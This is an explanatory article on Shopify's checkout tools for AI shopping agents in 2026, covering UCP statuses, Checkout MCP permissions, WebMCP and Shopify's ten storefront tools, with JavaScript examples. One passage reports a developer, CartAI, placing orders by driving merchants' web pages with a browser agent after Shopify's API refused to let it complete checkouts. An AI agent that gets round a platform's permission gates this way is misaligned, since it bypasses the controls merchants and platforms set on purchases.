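# Shopify's checkout tools for AI agents that shop in a web browser

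## What Shopify, its checkout and browser agents are

Shopify is a Canadian company whose software runs online stores for other businesses. On Monday 28 September 2026, it opened checkout, the last step of a purchase in those stores, to AI agents that work inside a shopper's web browser. Before then, Shopify's tools only let such an agent search a store, fill the cart and take the shopper to the checkout page. Now the agent can also work on the checkout page itself, where it can see the order's details, enter discount codes, set where and how the goods are delivered, and complete the purchase if the shopper approves. The new tools also cover payment, as Loupia (2026) reported the next day in *Shopify ouvre son checkout aux agents IA dans le navigateur*. Merchants did not have to switch anything on, according to McSaveney (2026) in *Shopify lets AI agents place orders, NZ stores switched on*.

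### The platform and the seller

Shopify rents merchants what they need to sell online, including a website, a catalogue, a way to take cards, and tools for tracking stock and orders. It also provides the checkout, the page or pages where a shopper turns a cart into a paid order. In a November 2025 press release, Shopify said its customers included "millions of businesses" in more than 175 countries, from one-person shops to Aldo, Supreme and Meta.

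Merchants design their own storefronts, but Shopify builds the checkout. Merchants can adjust its look and install apps that add a question or an offer, but the underlying program stays the same. That is why one release could reach so many stores on the same day, including the thousands in New Zealand that McSaveney was writing for.

The merchant is the seller, not Shopify. Shopify tells developers in *Carts and checkout for agents* that the merchant "always remains the merchant of record". The merchant of record is the business that is legally the seller, so it owes the shopper the goods and has to deal with the refund if they arrive broken. If a shopper's agent orders a lamp from a lighting shop, the seller is the lighting shop, not Shopify or the company behind the agent.

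Sales through Shopify are usually measured by gross merchandise volume, the dollar value of the orders it handles for merchants. EconoTimes' *Shopify Black Friday GMV Rises More Than 20% to $7.6 Billion* (2026) puts this at $119.145 billion for the third quarter of 2026, up 29 percent on the year before. Most of that money goes to the merchants. Shopify's own revenue for the quarter was $3.7 billion, or about three cents for each dollar sold. On Black Friday, merchants sold $7.6 billion, nearly six times the daily average for the third quarter. Sales for the whole weekend through Cyber Monday exceeded $18 billion, 24 percent more than in 2025, according to *Shopify records 24 percent increase in Black Friday Cyber Monday sales* (Nichols, 2026).

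AI accounts for a small part of this so far, although orders that AI services referred to Shopify stores had grown 3.3-fold by the third quarter, according to *Shopify revenue gains 32% to $3.7bn as AI-referred orders rise 3.3x* (Rijo, 2026). Not all of these orders are purchases by agents, since they include those from people who follow a link from a chatbot and then pay by hand.

### From cart to paid order

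A cart is a list of items and quantities. Any total it shows is an estimate, because the store may not yet have the delivery address. Suppose a shopper puts a $60 lamp in her cart and presses the checkout button. She first enters an email address or phone number, so that the merchant can send a receipt and delivery updates. Then she enters a delivery address and chooses from delivery methods at different prices, picking one that costs $8. Her 10 percent discount code reduces the price of the lamp to $54.

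The address also decides the tax. If she lives somewhere that charges 8 percent on goods and nothing on shipping, the tax is $4.32 and the total is $66.32. If she then changes the address to her brother's, in a state with no sales tax, the total drops to $62, and the available delivery methods may change too. Almost any entry can change the figures below it, so the total is final only once she has stopped making changes. This matters when a person or program asks her to approve the total.

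Next she chooses a saved card or types in a card number, then presses the button to pay. Before approving the charge, the bank that issued the card may ask her to prove that she is the cardholder, usually with a code or a tap in the bank's app. This check is called 3D Secure, and an agent has to leave it to the shopper. If the charge goes through, Shopify creates the order and shows the receipt on a "Thank you" page.

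Many real checkouts are more complicated than this. Some merchants still use an older version that spreads the steps over three pages. Some orders need extra information, and Shopify gives the example of parcels to South Korea, which require the recipient's personal customs code. An app that the merchant has installed may also add a step that the shopper has to handle on the page.

### Browser agents, and what one form field costs them

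A browser agent is an AI system that acts for a shopper on the same web pages she would visit herself. It may work in her own browser or in one that runs in the cloud. It can do most of the work in the background and notify her only when it needs her.

Several such products were in use in late 2026. Google has auto browse, a feature of Gemini in its Chrome browser. By mid-October, Google had announced auto browse only for paying subscribers in the United States and India. Meta launched its personal agent, Muse, in the United States. OpenAI's ChatGPT can call tools that a web page offers, and Search Engine Journal noted in August that ChatGPT might use standard browser functions when a page has no suitable tool.

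Those standard functions amount to browser automation, in which the agent operates the page as a person would, by looking at it, clicking and typing. This is easy for a person, but even a single form field can be difficult for an agent.

Suppose the agent has to enter a postcode. It first reads the page from a screenshot, the page's code, or the accessibility tree, an outline of the page that browsers produce for screen readers. A language model works out which box is for the postcode and whether that box belongs to the delivery or billing address. It then issues one instruction to click on the box and another to type. The page fetches new delivery prices and redraws part of itself, and a list of suggested addresses may drop down over the next field. The agent's information about the page is now out of date, so it has to take a new screenshot and run the model on the whole page again to learn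 whether the postcode went in and how it affected the price.

So one short entry can take several passes through a large model, and a checkout has many fields. Each pass takes time and costs money, and the agent can make a mistake, such as clicking where a button was a second ago or taking a suggested address for the one the shopper gave. Shopify's *Web MCP tools*, the documentation for its storefront tools, describes this way of working as "slow and error-prone". Shopify has an interest in saying so because it offers the alternative, but the description is plausible for the reasons above.

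The alternative is a tool, a named action with defined inputs and outputs that an agent can call. WebMCP is a proposed web standard that lets a page offer such tools to an agent through the browser. With a tool for updating the checkout, the agent sends the postcode, labelled as the delivery postcode, and gets back the updated purchase as data, including prices. It doesn't have to find the postcode box or look at the page again.

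Shopify's engineering article *Shipping WebMCP tools for storefronts and Checkout* (2026) argues that people should not need a frontier model just to browse the web, when a simple one, perhaps running on their own device, could do the job with the right tools. The article accepts that models will get better at clicking through pages, so its argument seems stronger than one that depends on them staying bad at it.

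The same article also describes a problem with consent. Many merchants require the shopper to provide or agree to something before a sale can go through. An agent that works by clicking has to notice this requirement in the text of the page, whereas a tool can return it as a labelled part of its reply and indicate that the shopper must now act.

### Three ways for an agent to deal with a store

Shopify distinguishes and supports three ways for agents to shop, not all of which use a browser. An agent can call the merchant's systems from a server, embed part of the store in its own interface, or work on the real site beside the shopper, which Shopify calls co-browsing.

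In the server arrangement, the agent can work without an open web page. It sends requests straight to the store's systems, usually through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for how AI agents call tools on a server. The server publishes a list of its tools, giving each tool's name, what it does and the inputs it takes. The agent's software passes this list to the language model. When a tool fits what the shopper has asked for, the model names the tool and fills in the inputs. The software then sends the request to the server, which runs the tool and returns the result as data. Because every MCP server describes its tools in the same format, a developer does not have to write a new connection for each store.

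To estimate the price of two lamps, for example, an agent calls Shopify's `create_cart` tool with the lamps as input and receives a cart with estimated totals. To change the order, it calls `update_cart`. The new request replaces the whole cart, so sending only a shade to add would remove the lamps. Any agent can use these cart tools without identifying itself, because nobody has committed to buying anything yet. Shopify requires authentication or a signed request for the checkout tools on the server.

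Shopify runs its own MCP server, Shop MCP, which covers many merchants at once. Shopify's *Build shopping into your agent* explains that a shopper who has not signed in to Shop, the company's service for shoppers, reviews the order and pays on the merchant's checkout page. If the shopper has signed in, the agent completes the checkout after the shopper confirms the total and selects a payment method. The shopper can use cards from Shop Pay, Shopify's wallet, which stores addresses and payment cards for use across stores. Instead of Shop MCP, developers can work directly with the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), an open standard that Shopify developed with Google for purchases through agents. They need Shopify's permission before their agents may complete a checkout, and without it the shopper pays on the merchant's page.

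Embedding shows part of the store inside the agent's app. For example, a shopper who has been discussing lamps with an assistant can fill in the merchant's own checkout in the assistant's window. Shopify has a separate protocol for this, the Embedded Checkout Protocol.

In co-browsing, the agent acts on the store's website, in the tab the shopper has open. When it adds a lamp, the lamp appears in the cart she is looking at, and if the merchant's design slides a panel open whenever somebody adds an item, the panel opens for the agent too. Google's Chrome team, quoted in Search Engine Journal, says that with WebMCP "the agent is a guest on your platform", whereas with MCP the merchant's application is a guest within the agent.

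Merchants have a commercial reason to care whether a sale happens in a chat window or on their own pages. A shopper who buys through a chat window may hardly notice which store she bought from. If her agent works on the store's own pages, she still sees the store's name, its photographs and whatever else the merchant has put there. Shopify considers co-browsing particularly important because it lets merchants keep their brand and their relationship with the customer.

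The arrangements describe how an agent is working at a given moment, and one product can use more than one of them. For example, the start-up nekuda describes ChatGPT as a remote agent that shops through the MCP server every Shopify store already runs (*🚨 Breaking 🚨 Shopify Stores are Getting WebMCP*), but ChatGPT can also call the tools on an open page.

Shopify is enthusiastic about co-browsing, but it recommends that developers use its server tools, known as Checkout MCP, because an agent that uses them does not depend on the shopper's browser and can create, update and complete a checkout from wherever it runs. It advises developers to use the tools of 28 September, Checkout WebMCP, only when their agent is already operating in the shopper's browser. A company building a shopping assistant from scratch therefore has good reason to skip the web page. But Shopify cannot choose which agents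 shoppers bring, and an agent already in the browser tab will try to use the checkout whether or not anyone has given it tools.

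## 2025 to summer 2026: from a notice against unattended purchases to a shared checkout protocol

In July 2025, more than a year before it opened checkout to browser agents, Shopify added a notice to its merchants' robots.txt files that seemed to bar such agents. A robots.txt file lists the pages of a website that search engines' crawlers and other bots should leave alone. The notice began "Checkouts are for humans", according to Shopifreaks' *Shopify & Amazon block agentic AI bots and begin the war* (2025). It prohibited automated scraping, "buy-for-me" agents and any process that "completes payment without a final review step". Developers with a legitimate product had to use Checkout Kit, Shopify's software for showing a merchant's checkout inside another app.

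The first line of the notice rules out every agent at checkout, while the end of the next sentence rules out only payments that nobody has reviewed. Shopify's own explanation was milder than either. Ilya Grigorik, an engineer who advises Shopify's chief executive, wrote on X that the change "doesn't add or remove any rules for bots or agents", according to Modern Retail's *Shopify quietly sets boundaries for AI agents on merchant sites* (2025). He called it "a comment for curious humans".

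Bots ignore comments in robots.txt and follow only the directives, which Shopify had not changed. An agent that could click through a Shopify checkout before the notice could therefore still do so afterwards. Juozas Kaziukėnas, an e-commerce analyst interviewed by Modern Retail, read the notice as a message to developers likely to try building automated checkouts on top of Shopify merchants' stores. He seems to be right, since the notice also offered those developers an approved alternative.

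### Buying inside ChatGPT

Two months later, on 29 September 2025, OpenAI launched Instant Checkout, which let ChatGPT users in the United States buy from American sellers on the marketplace Etsy without leaving the chat. The purchase included a final review but did not use the merchant's checkout page. OpenAI's *Buy it in ChatGPT* (2025) said that more than a million Shopify merchants were "coming soon". Goldman (2025), in *How OpenAI and Stripe's latest move could blow up online shopping*, described shopping inside a chat as "a kind of holy grail for consumers".

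A shopper could ask ChatGPT for running shoes under $100, tap "Buy" on one of the results, and confirm the order, delivery and payment details. ChatGPT then sent the order to the merchant through the Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP), an open standard OpenAI had developed with the payments company Stripe. The merchant accepted or declined the order, took the payment through its usual provider and shipped the shoes. It remained the legal seller and paid OpenAI a small fee. To protect the shopper's card details, ChatGPT sent a payment token in their place, which worked only for a specific merchant and amount.

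Instant Checkout met the condition in Shopify's notice because the shopper confirmed each step. But it could handle only one item at a time when it launched, and the shopper never saw the merchant's own checkout, including any loyalty scheme or delivery choices built into it.

Shopify and Google designed UCP to cover more of a real checkout. Shopify announced the protocol on 11 January in *The agentic commerce platform* (2026), saying that shoppers would be able to enter discount codes and loyalty details in a chat, choose how often a subscription bills them, and accept terms such as "final sale". Some merchants would still need something that an agent could not supply. Shopify's example was a furniture retailer that requires the customer to pick a delivery date and time. UCP gave such a retailer a standard way to tell the agent what it needed from the customer.

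By then Instant Checkout was struggling. On 3 March 2026 Shopify's president told an investor conference that only around a dozen merchants on the platform were selling through AI tools of any kind, according to Retail Systems' *OpenAI to pivot from ‘Instant Checkout’ ChatGPT feature months after launch*. Forrester's *Power Couple OpenAI + Amazon May Have Just Won Consumer Agentic Commerce* says OpenAI removed the feature the next day.

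OpenAI gave its reason three weeks later in *Powering Product Discovery in ChatGPT* (2026). The first version of Instant Checkout had been less flexible than the company wanted. Merchants could now use their own checkouts, and OpenAI would concentrate on helping people find products. ChatGPT users buying from a Shopify merchant would now complete the purchase on the merchant's online store, in a browser window inside the app.

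The best-known figure on how Instant Checkout performed comes from Walmart executive Daniel Danker, who told WIRED that the conversion rate, the share of shoppers who go on to buy, was a third as high when shoppers bought inside ChatGPT as when they were sent to Walmart's website. Axios' *Retailers split on AI checkout options amid mixed results* (2026) repeated the figure.

That is a large gap, but it is hard to know what caused it. The reported figure doesn't show whether the two groups were looking at the same products or were equally ready to buy. It also doesn't separate the effect of where the checkout was from the effect of how well it worked. A shopper who wanted six things from Walmart had good reason to give up on a checkout that took only one, but might have been willing to pay in the chat if it had taken all six.

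Within ChatGPT, Walmart replaced Instant Checkout with its own app, which supports Walmart accounts, loyalty benefits and payments. Gap, by contrast, said it would let people buy its products directly in Gemini, using Google's new protocol.

### How a UCP checkout works

Before an agent can buy anything through UCP, it has to find out what the store supports by fetching the store's profile, a file at `/.well-known/ucp` on the store's website. For example, the San Francisco Museum of Modern Art's gift shop, which runs on Shopify, has a profile that lists the UCP versions it supports, the addresses for requests, its capabilities and its payment handlers, according to SFMOMA Museum Store's *Agent Instructions*.

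A capability is something the store can do through the protocol, such as run a checkout. An extension adds to a capability. In the Universal Commerce Protocol (2026), delivery is an extension of checkout, so a shop that sells only downloads can leave it out. A payment handler specifies how to collect one type of payment, such as Google Pay or Shop Pay. The agent has a profile too, and it includes the profile's address in its requests so the store can work out what both sides support.

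The agent then creates a checkout and receives a checkout object, the structured record of the purchase. Universal Commerce Protocol's *Checkout Capability* lists the object's main fields as an ID, the items, the currency, the totals, a status and any messages about problems. The object also includes links to documents such as the merchant's terms and privacy policy, which the agent's app has to display. The object expires after six hours unless the merchant sets a different limit.

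Suppose the agent is buying the $60 lamp from the earlier example. It creates a checkout with the lamp and the shopper's email address. The merchant's system returns the checkout object with the status `incomplete` and a message that the delivery address is missing. The agent sends an update with the address, the $8 delivery option and the 10 percent discount code. The system then returns the object with the status `ready_for_complete` and a total of 6632, which means $66.32 because UCP gives amounts in cents.

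UCP normally requires the shopper to approve the order outside the agent's conversation. Once she has, the agent's app submits the payment. The status may briefly be `complete_in_progress` while the merchant's system processes the request. Then it becomes `completed`, and the checkout object includes an order number and a link to the order. Nobody can change the checkout after that. If the session expires before completion, the status is `canceled` and the agent has to start again.

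The remaining status, `requires_escalation`, means that the agent must return the purchase to the shopper. To show how an agent should deal with it, the specification gives an example of a checkout with three problems:

| Problem | Label in the message | Who resolves it |
|---|---|---|
| The phone number is in the wrong format | `recoverable` | The agent, by sending an update |
| The merchant needs a delivery window | `requires_buyer_input` | The shopper, on the merchant's page |
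| The order is over $500 and needs extra verification | `requires_buyer_review` | The shopper, on the merchant's page |

The agent should correct the phone number first, so that the shopper has to deal only with problems that require her. The other two labels lead to the same page, but they let the agent explain why she is going there. The first means that something is still missing from the order, and the second means that the order is complete and needs only her approval.

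She gets to that page through the `continue_url`, a web address that the merchant must supply whenever the status is `requires_escalation`. It should open the checkout as the agent left it, with the lamp, the address and the discount already there. The recommended method is to store the checkout on the merchant's server and have the URL point to it. The link gives access to the shopper's checkout, so Shopify tells developers to share it only with her and to keep it out of their logs.

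Some products can require a handoff even when the order is simple. A jar of nut butter, for example, may come with an allergen warning that the agent's app has to show beside the product and that the shopper cannot dismiss. An app that can't show the warning this way must send the shopper to the merchant's page. This would often apply to text-only chat windows and voice assistants.

Prices can also depend on a claim the merchant hasn't checked yet. If the agent says that the shopper has the merchant's store card, the merchant may show her the cardholder's price straight away, but it has to verify the claim before it completes the order. If she pays with a different card, she has to switch to the store card or give up the discount, in which case the agent needs her agreement to the new total.

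These statuses have been in the Universal Commerce Protocol since its January 2026 version. Later work has dealt with less common problems, such as a connection that drops just after the agent submits the payment. The agent then can't tell whether the order went through, and trying again could charge the shopper twice. A later draft of the Universal Commerce Protocol's *Checkout Capability* requires the agent to look up the checkout first. If that doesn't show whether the order went through, the agent may resend the identical request with the same idempotency key, a unique code that lets the merchant's system recognise a repeat.

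### Completing an order from a server

Checkout MCP, Shopify's set of checkout tools for servers, follows this specification. Its five tools, `create_checkout`, `get_checkout`, `update_checkout`, `complete_checkout` and `cancel_checkout`, each return the checkout object.

An agent that has already built a cart can pass the cart's ID to `create_checkout`, and the store will copy the items into the checkout. Shopify's *Checkout MCP* warns developers to resend any discount codes, because Shopify may not reapply them automatically. If the agent leaves out a code, a lamp it quoted at $54 could come to $60 at checkout.

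What an agent may do depends on how it identifies itself. Shopify's *Auth and rate limiting* describes three levels:

| How the agent identifies itself | Search and carts | Create and update a checkout | Complete a checkout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | Yes | No | No |
| Signs its requests | Yes | Yes | No |
| Uses a token issued by Shopify | Yes | Yes | Only with Shopify's permission |

Agents with a token must also send the shopper's IP address with every tool call to a store. Shopify does not accept a placeholder, and it tells developers that a call from a scheduled job with no shopper present will fail. This requirement comes closer to blocking unattended purchases than the comment in robots.txt did, but it is still a weak barrier because an IP address does not prove that anyone is watching.

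In mid-2026, several outside developers encountered what the last column of the table describes. One was CartAI, which provides checkout software for other people's agents. In a post on Shopify's developer forum, *Seeking guidance on `complete_checkout` for agentic commerce platform*, CartAI reported that everything worked on real stores except the final call. The call first failed because it lacked the shopper's IP address, and CartAI could not find the name of the required field in the documentation. After someone on the forum supplied the name, the call went through, but Shopify's system rejected the checkout as "ineligible for completion via API", meaning by a direct request from software.

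CartAI later posted the details of one attempt. The goods cost $12.99, shipping was $5.99 and tax was $1.56, for a total of $20.54. The checkout status reached `ready_for_complete`. When the agent submitted a card, the status changed to `requires_escalation`, with an instruction to use the `continue_url`. Shopify's system had discarded the card details before attempting any payment, so the card was not charged.

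One case suggests that Shopify was turning away agents even when a person supervised the purchase. In *How can a Token-tier UCP client obtain permission to call complete_checkout*, Amadon asked about Gratos, a gifting service whose buyers review the merchant, products, recipient, shipping method and final total, and then explicitly confirm the purchase. Gratos got the same refusal, even though its process included the final review that the 2025 notice had demanded.

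A Shopify employee explained the refusals in that discussion. To complete a checkout, an agent needed permission on its token and a merchant that had enabled the agent's channel in its shop. Merchants could enable only agents that Shopify had already accepted into the programme. Shopify accepted agents case by case and had no public application form or waiting list. The status `ready_for_complete` meant only that the checkout's data was complete, not that the agent was allowed to place the order.

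A store's profile doesn't show which agents may complete a purchase there, which is a drawback for developers. CartAI compared the profiles of several merchants and found no difference between them. A developer without an arrangement with Shopify could build the whole process, see a checkout reach `ready_for_complete`, and learn only from the last call that the shopper would have to finish the purchase.

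The restriction was still in place in November 2026. In its documentation that month, Shopify still told most developers to send the shopper to the `continue_url` and to reserve `complete_checkout` for agents with permission. Shopify's developer forum lists new requests for payment access throughout October, and the discussion Amadon had started was still active on 6 November. The tools Shopify released for browser agents on 28 September had not changed the rule for servers.

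CartAI told Shopify that it was already completing orders on Shopify stores with a browser agent, that this was "working fine", and that it would prefer to use UCP if Shopify let it. So the refusal had not stopped CartAI's agents from placing orders, but they were placing them through the merchants' web pages, a method Shopify itself considers slow and error-prone.

### Where a purchase should finish

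By the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Shopify were both sending most shoppers to the merchant's own checkout to pay. The merchant's checkout can handle cases that the agent's tools cannot, which is a better argument for this approach than the Walmart figure that is often given first. These cases include the furniture delivery slot and some payment methods. In the discussion of `complete_checkout`, an Indian shopping app reported that two of its merchants took payments through the Indian companies Razorpay and Cashfree, but that the stores' UCP profiles listed neither. Shopify confirmed that UCP did not yet cover such regional services. A shopper who wants to use one has to pay on the merchant's page.

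Agents could still use the checkout, and Shopify no longer told them to stay away from it. Shopify's *agents.md.liquid* explains that every store now has a Shopify-generated file of instructions for agents. The museum shop's copy from July 2026 mentions "buy-for-me" agents again, but now recommends that they install the Shop skill, a set of instructions for purchasing across Shopify stores with Shop Pay. The 2025 requirement for a final review remained, and agents still could not pay without the shopper's explicit consent.

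The `continue_url` suits an agent in a chat or on a server, which prepares the order and sends the shopper a link to the merchant's page, where she pays. The link is much less useful to an agent in her browser, because it leads to a page that she and the agent may already have open. That agent could help her finish on the merchant's site, but in mid-2026 it still had no checkout tools to call there and could only click and type.

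## June to August 2026: WebMCP and store tools that stopped before payment

In June 2026, Google began a public trial of WebMCP in Chrome. Websites that joined could offer tools to agents working on their pages. Shopify added ten tools to its merchants' storefronts that summer. An agent in the shopper's browser could use them to search a store, fill the cart and open the checkout page, but it had no tools to use on that page.

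### Who proposed WebMCP and who opposes it

The feature first appeared in July 2025 as the Script Tools API, in Chromium's *Intent to Prototype* (2025). Chromium is the open-source project behind Chrome, Microsoft Edge and several other browsers. Engineers at Google and Microsoft then developed the proposal together in a community group of the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which publishes web standards. The W3C's (2026) minutes of a February meeting list two new members from Shopify, including Ilya Grigorik, who had explained the robots.txt notice the year before.

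*WebMCP* is a draft specification from the W3C's Web Machine Learning Community Group, which anyone can join. Community group reports are not W3C standards, and the draft carries a notice that it is not on the track to become one. It has also changed enough that a site that built tools for the first preview in February would have had to rewrite some of its code. *WebMCP connects the Web to AI Assistants and Agents* (Nabors, 2026) lists two functions that the group cut in March, another that it replaced weeks later, and a move of the whole interface from one part of the browser's programming environment to another.

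Apple's Safari team formally opposed WebMCP in June. The team argued that if an agent has trouble with a site, the site's HTML is missing information, and developers should add it there. For example, if a shop's add-to-cart button shows only a picture of a basket, a proper label in the HTML would help both an agent and a blind shopper using a screen reader, while a WebMCP tool would help only the agent. Grigsby (2026) quoted this argument in *Improvements to Web for AI Should Benefit All Users* and added "Amen". The Safari team also doubted that tools would be as reliable as their supporters hoped, because an agent still has to choose a tool by interpreting a description in ordinary language (quoted in hidde.blog's *Agents and closing gaps with existing semantics*).

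Supporters of WebMCP replied in the public record of a review by the W3C's Technical Architecture Group (TAG), which examines the design of proposed web features. Dominic Farolino of Google pointed out that Apple's own assistant, Siri, operates Mac apps through a system much like WebMCP, even though Mac apps are known for being accessible. Yoav Weiss, who was deploying WebMCP on Shopify's storefronts, argued that HTML could perhaps gain a standard way to mark an "add to cart" button, but this would cover only one of the many things a shop's tools do. W3C TAG's *Incubation* (2026) also includes a comment from Idan Levin of nekuda, the start-up that makes a shopping agent. He wrote that better labels help an agent understand a page, but the agent still has to read the page, act, wait and read it again.

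Levin's point seems the strongest of these for a checkout, because almost any entry there can change the price. But it doesn't address the Safari team's concern about people. Weiss considered better HTML a useful addition to WebMCP, and a site can have both, but its developers may take less care over labels once agents no longer depend on them. Some TAG members share that worry.

The TAG posted its initial concerns on 26 October, while its review was still under way. Its members feared that some sites might end up working only through agents, and they asked the proposal's supporters to address this and other problems before browsers made WebMCP a permanent feature. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, was neutral on the proposal in August. By October, Google was working with Mozilla on changes that might win its support.

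### What Chrome's trial allowed

Before June, developers could test WebMCP by turning on an experimental setting in Chrome. Shoppers were unlikely to do that, so shops had little reason to build WebMCP tools for them.

An origin trial makes an unfinished feature available on real websites for a limited time. Once a developer registers a site's domain, the browser enables the feature for the site's visitors, who don't have to change a setting. Google (2026) opened registration for the WebMCP trial on 9 June, starting with Chrome 149. Microsoft ran a similar trial in Edge, and Microsoft's *WebMCP* gives the trial's end date as 17 November.

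Chrome's engineers wanted to learn how well the interface suited tasks in areas such as online shopping. They also planned to measure how often agents used tools and how long the calls took. Chromium's *Intent to Experiment* (2026) sets the trial for Chrome versions 149 to 156, with a permanent release planned for version 157. That plan did not commit Google to keeping the interface as it was, but the W3C AI Knowledge Representation Community Group warned that the draft's design would become "effectively permanent" as more software came to rely on it.

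Shoppers also needed an agent that could call the tools. Google said in May that Gemini in Chrome would support WebMCP "soon", and several browser extensions already did. OpenAI added support to the browser built into its ChatGPT desktop app on 25 August, according to Search Engine Journal's *WebMCP Connects AI Agents To Actions Inside Websites*. The feature worked only with certain models and was not available to business or university workspaces.

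### How a page offers a tool and an agent calls it

Suppose a lamp shop wants agents to be able to add products to a shopper's cart. When its page loads, it runs a short piece of JavaScript, the programming language of web pages, to register a tool with the browser:

```js
await document.modelContext.registerTool({
  name: 'add_to_cart',
  description: 'Add a product to the cart. Returns the whole cart.',
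  inputSchema: {
    type: 'object',
    properties: {
      productId: { type: 'string' },
      quantity: { type: 'integer', minimum: 1 }
    },
    required: ['productId', 'quantity']
  },
  execute: async ({ productId, quantity }) => {
    return await shop.addToCart(productId, quantity);
  }
});
```

The name identifies the tool, and a language model uses the description to decide when to call it. The input schema lists what the agent must send, in this case a product ID as text and a quantity of at least one. When an agent calls the tool, the code in `execute` runs and passes the request to `shop.addToCart`, which stands for the code that the shop's own "Add to cart" button already uses. Chrome's engineers hoped that most tools would be thin wrappers like this, so that developers would not have to write every feature twice.

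An agent in a browser extension, for example, could then find the tool and order two lamps:

```js
const tools = await document.modelContext.getTools();
const addToCart = tools.find(tool => tool.name === 'add_to_cart');

const reply = await document.modelContext.executeTool(
  addToCart,
  JSON.stringify({ productId: 'brass-lamp', quantity: 2 })
);
const cart = JSON.parse(reply);
```

The first line gets the page's tools from the browser. For each one, the agent receives the name, description and input schema, but not the shop's code. As with MCP, a language model picks a tool and supplies the inputs. `executeTool()` passes those inputs to the page, which runs the shop's code and returns the result as structured data. If the lamps cost $60 each, the agent can read the estimated total of $120 from the result without looking for it on the screen.

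Chrome 153 required the inputs as text, which `JSON.stringify` produces. Shopify told developers that Chrome planned to accept inputs without this step from version 155. An agent built for Chrome 153 could therefore fail because of the input format even if it had chosen the right tool.

An agent built into the browser does not have to run this code itself. Brosset (2026), in *WebMCP updates clarifications and next steps*, explains that the browser can translate a page's tools into MCP's format for the agent. The shop's developers write only JavaScript functions. If MCP changes, browser makers can update the translation without breaking the shop's tools.

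The list of tools can change while the page is open. If the last lamp sells out, the shop's code can withdraw `add_to_cart`, and the browser sends a `toolchange` event to signal that the agent should fetch the list again. Moving to another page removes all the old page's tools, and the new page may register different ones or none. If a tool causes the move, the old page may disappear before the tool returns a result, in which case `executeTool()` returns `null` (no data).

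Many pages also contain frames, which display material from another site, such as an advertisement. By default, these frames cannot register tools. For an agent script on the main page to use a frame's tools, the main page must allow the frame to register them, and the frame must list the main page's site as one that may use them (Klepper and Beaufort, 2026, *Imperative API*). The script must then request tools from the frame's site specifically.

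Developers can also make a tool by adding a few attributes to an HTML form, and the browser derives the tool's inputs from the form's fields. This suits a contact form, but many tasks in a shop, such as switching a product photo from the black lamp to the brass one, don't involve a form.

### How WebMCP differs from MCP

Klepper and Kulikowski (2026), in *When to use WebMCP and MCP*, compare an MCP server to a company's call centre and WebMCP to an expert in its shop. The practical differences are these:

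| | Tool on an MCP server | WebMCP tool |
|---|---|---|
| Where the code runs | On the server | In the open web page |
| Whose login it uses | The agent connection's own credentials | The shopper's current session |
| What the shopper sees | Nothing, or a display in the agent's app | The store's website, with the agent working on it |
| What happens when the tab closes | The tool stays available | The tool disappears |

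The code in a page may still send requests to a server. nekuda found in July that Shopify's search and product tools got their results from the same MCP server that remote agents use. But because the request starts in the shopper's tab, a tool can use any information the store already has about the visit.

For example, a decorator may have signed in to a store that gives decorators 20 percent off. A tool on the store's page can return her price of $48 for a $60 lamp without another login. An agent calling the server would first need some way to show that she qualifies. But the shared login also gives the agent access to her account, which creates risks that a public product search doesn't have.

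An agent can use a page's tools only while the page is open, which limits the jobs it can do with them. A server-based agent could check the lamp's price every night for a month without keeping a page open. An agent that depends on the page's tools must also visit a store to find out whether the store has any, so WebMCP does little to help a shopper find a shop, though it can help her once she is there.

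### Shopify's ten storefront tools

Shopify deployed its tools before announcing them. In July, nekuda noticed a new script, `webmcp-0.0.3.js`, loading on Shopify stores. nekuda checked more than ten brands, including Reebok, Steve Madden and Fenty Beauty, and found the same ten tools on all of their stores.

Shopify could do this because it hosts most merchants' storefronts, which use templates written in its Liquid language. Merchants who run a separate storefront with Hydrogen, Shopify's toolkit for developers, had to install an update themselves.

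Shopify announced the tools on 5 August in *WebMCP support for Liquid and Hydrogen storefronts* (2026). It described them as "live today" on every Liquid storefront, with nothing for merchants to install. The entry's metadata gives an effective date of 21 August, but the tools were available before then, since nekuda had used them in July and Weiss wrote on 18 August that Shopify's storefronts already had them. The date may be left over from an earlier plan, but Shopify did not explain it.

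The original tools fell into four groups:

| Group | Tool | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Catalogue | `search_catalog` | Searched the store |
| | `browse_store` | Listed collections or the products in one of them |
| | `get_product` | Returned a product's details, prices and available options |
| | `show_variant` | Opened a product page with a particular option selected |
| Cart | `get_cart` | Returned the items, quantities and totals |
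| | `update_cart` | Changed the items or quantities |
| | `cancel_cart` | Emptied the cart |
| Checkout and orders | `proceed_to_checkout` | Took the shopper to checkout |
| | `manage_orders` | Took the shopper to her order history |
| Other content | `search_shop_policies_and_faqs` | Looked up the store's policies and common questions |

Suppose a shopper asks for a brass lamp under $70 that she can return if it doesn't suit the room. The agent uses `search_catalog` to find lamps and `get_product` to check that one comes in brass and is in stock. It then calls `show_variant` to open the brass version in the shopper's tab, and uses the policies tool to check whether she can return it.

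The cart tools have to account for changes the shopper makes herself. She might remove a second lamp while the agent is preparing to add a shade. Like the server tool of the same name, `update_cart` replaces the whole cart, so an agent working from an old list could put the lamp back. Shopify's later documentation says that if the shopper has changed the cart since the agent last read it, the tool leaves the cart as it is and returns the current version so the agent can try again.

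`manage_orders` opens the page where the shopper can check an order's delivery, after asking her to log in if necessary. It does not send the agent a list of her past purchases. The agent still has to read the page to tell her when the lamp will arrive.

Using the same tools everywhere simplified the release but had drawbacks. nekuda found that some tools failed on certain pages, and suggested that stores would eventually want their own tools, such as a size guide on a page selling clothes. Search Engine Journal noted that Shopify had written the tools' descriptions for every merchant, and that its published documentation did not address whether merchants could change the descriptions or turn off individual tools.

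Shopify's release could also account for much of the gap between JavaScript and HTML tool registrations in Chrome's WebMCP trial, which makes that gap hard to interpret. On 6 August, Farolino reported that sites in the trial had registered tools about 172 million times through JavaScript and about 20,000 times through HTML forms. He considered this a sign that developers strongly preferred JavaScript. But a page has to register its tools again each time it loads, so with ten tools on every Shopify page, 17.2 million page loads would produce 172 million registrations.

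Shopify also wanted to know whether the tools were helping anyone. W3C's *WebML CG Teleconference* (2026) records that Weiss raised this with the community group on 20 August. Site owners can count calls to their tools, but they may not know which agent made them or whether shoppers got what they wanted. An agent that calls `get_product` 12 times may be comparing lamps carefully or making calls it doesn't need. Farolino favoured a broader reporting system that would also cover agents using sites without WebMCP, but the group left the question open.

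### Why the agent stopped at the checkout page

`proceed_to_checkout` checked that the cart wasn't empty and then opened the checkout page. Unlike the server tool `create_checkout`, it didn't give the agent a checkout object to read and update.

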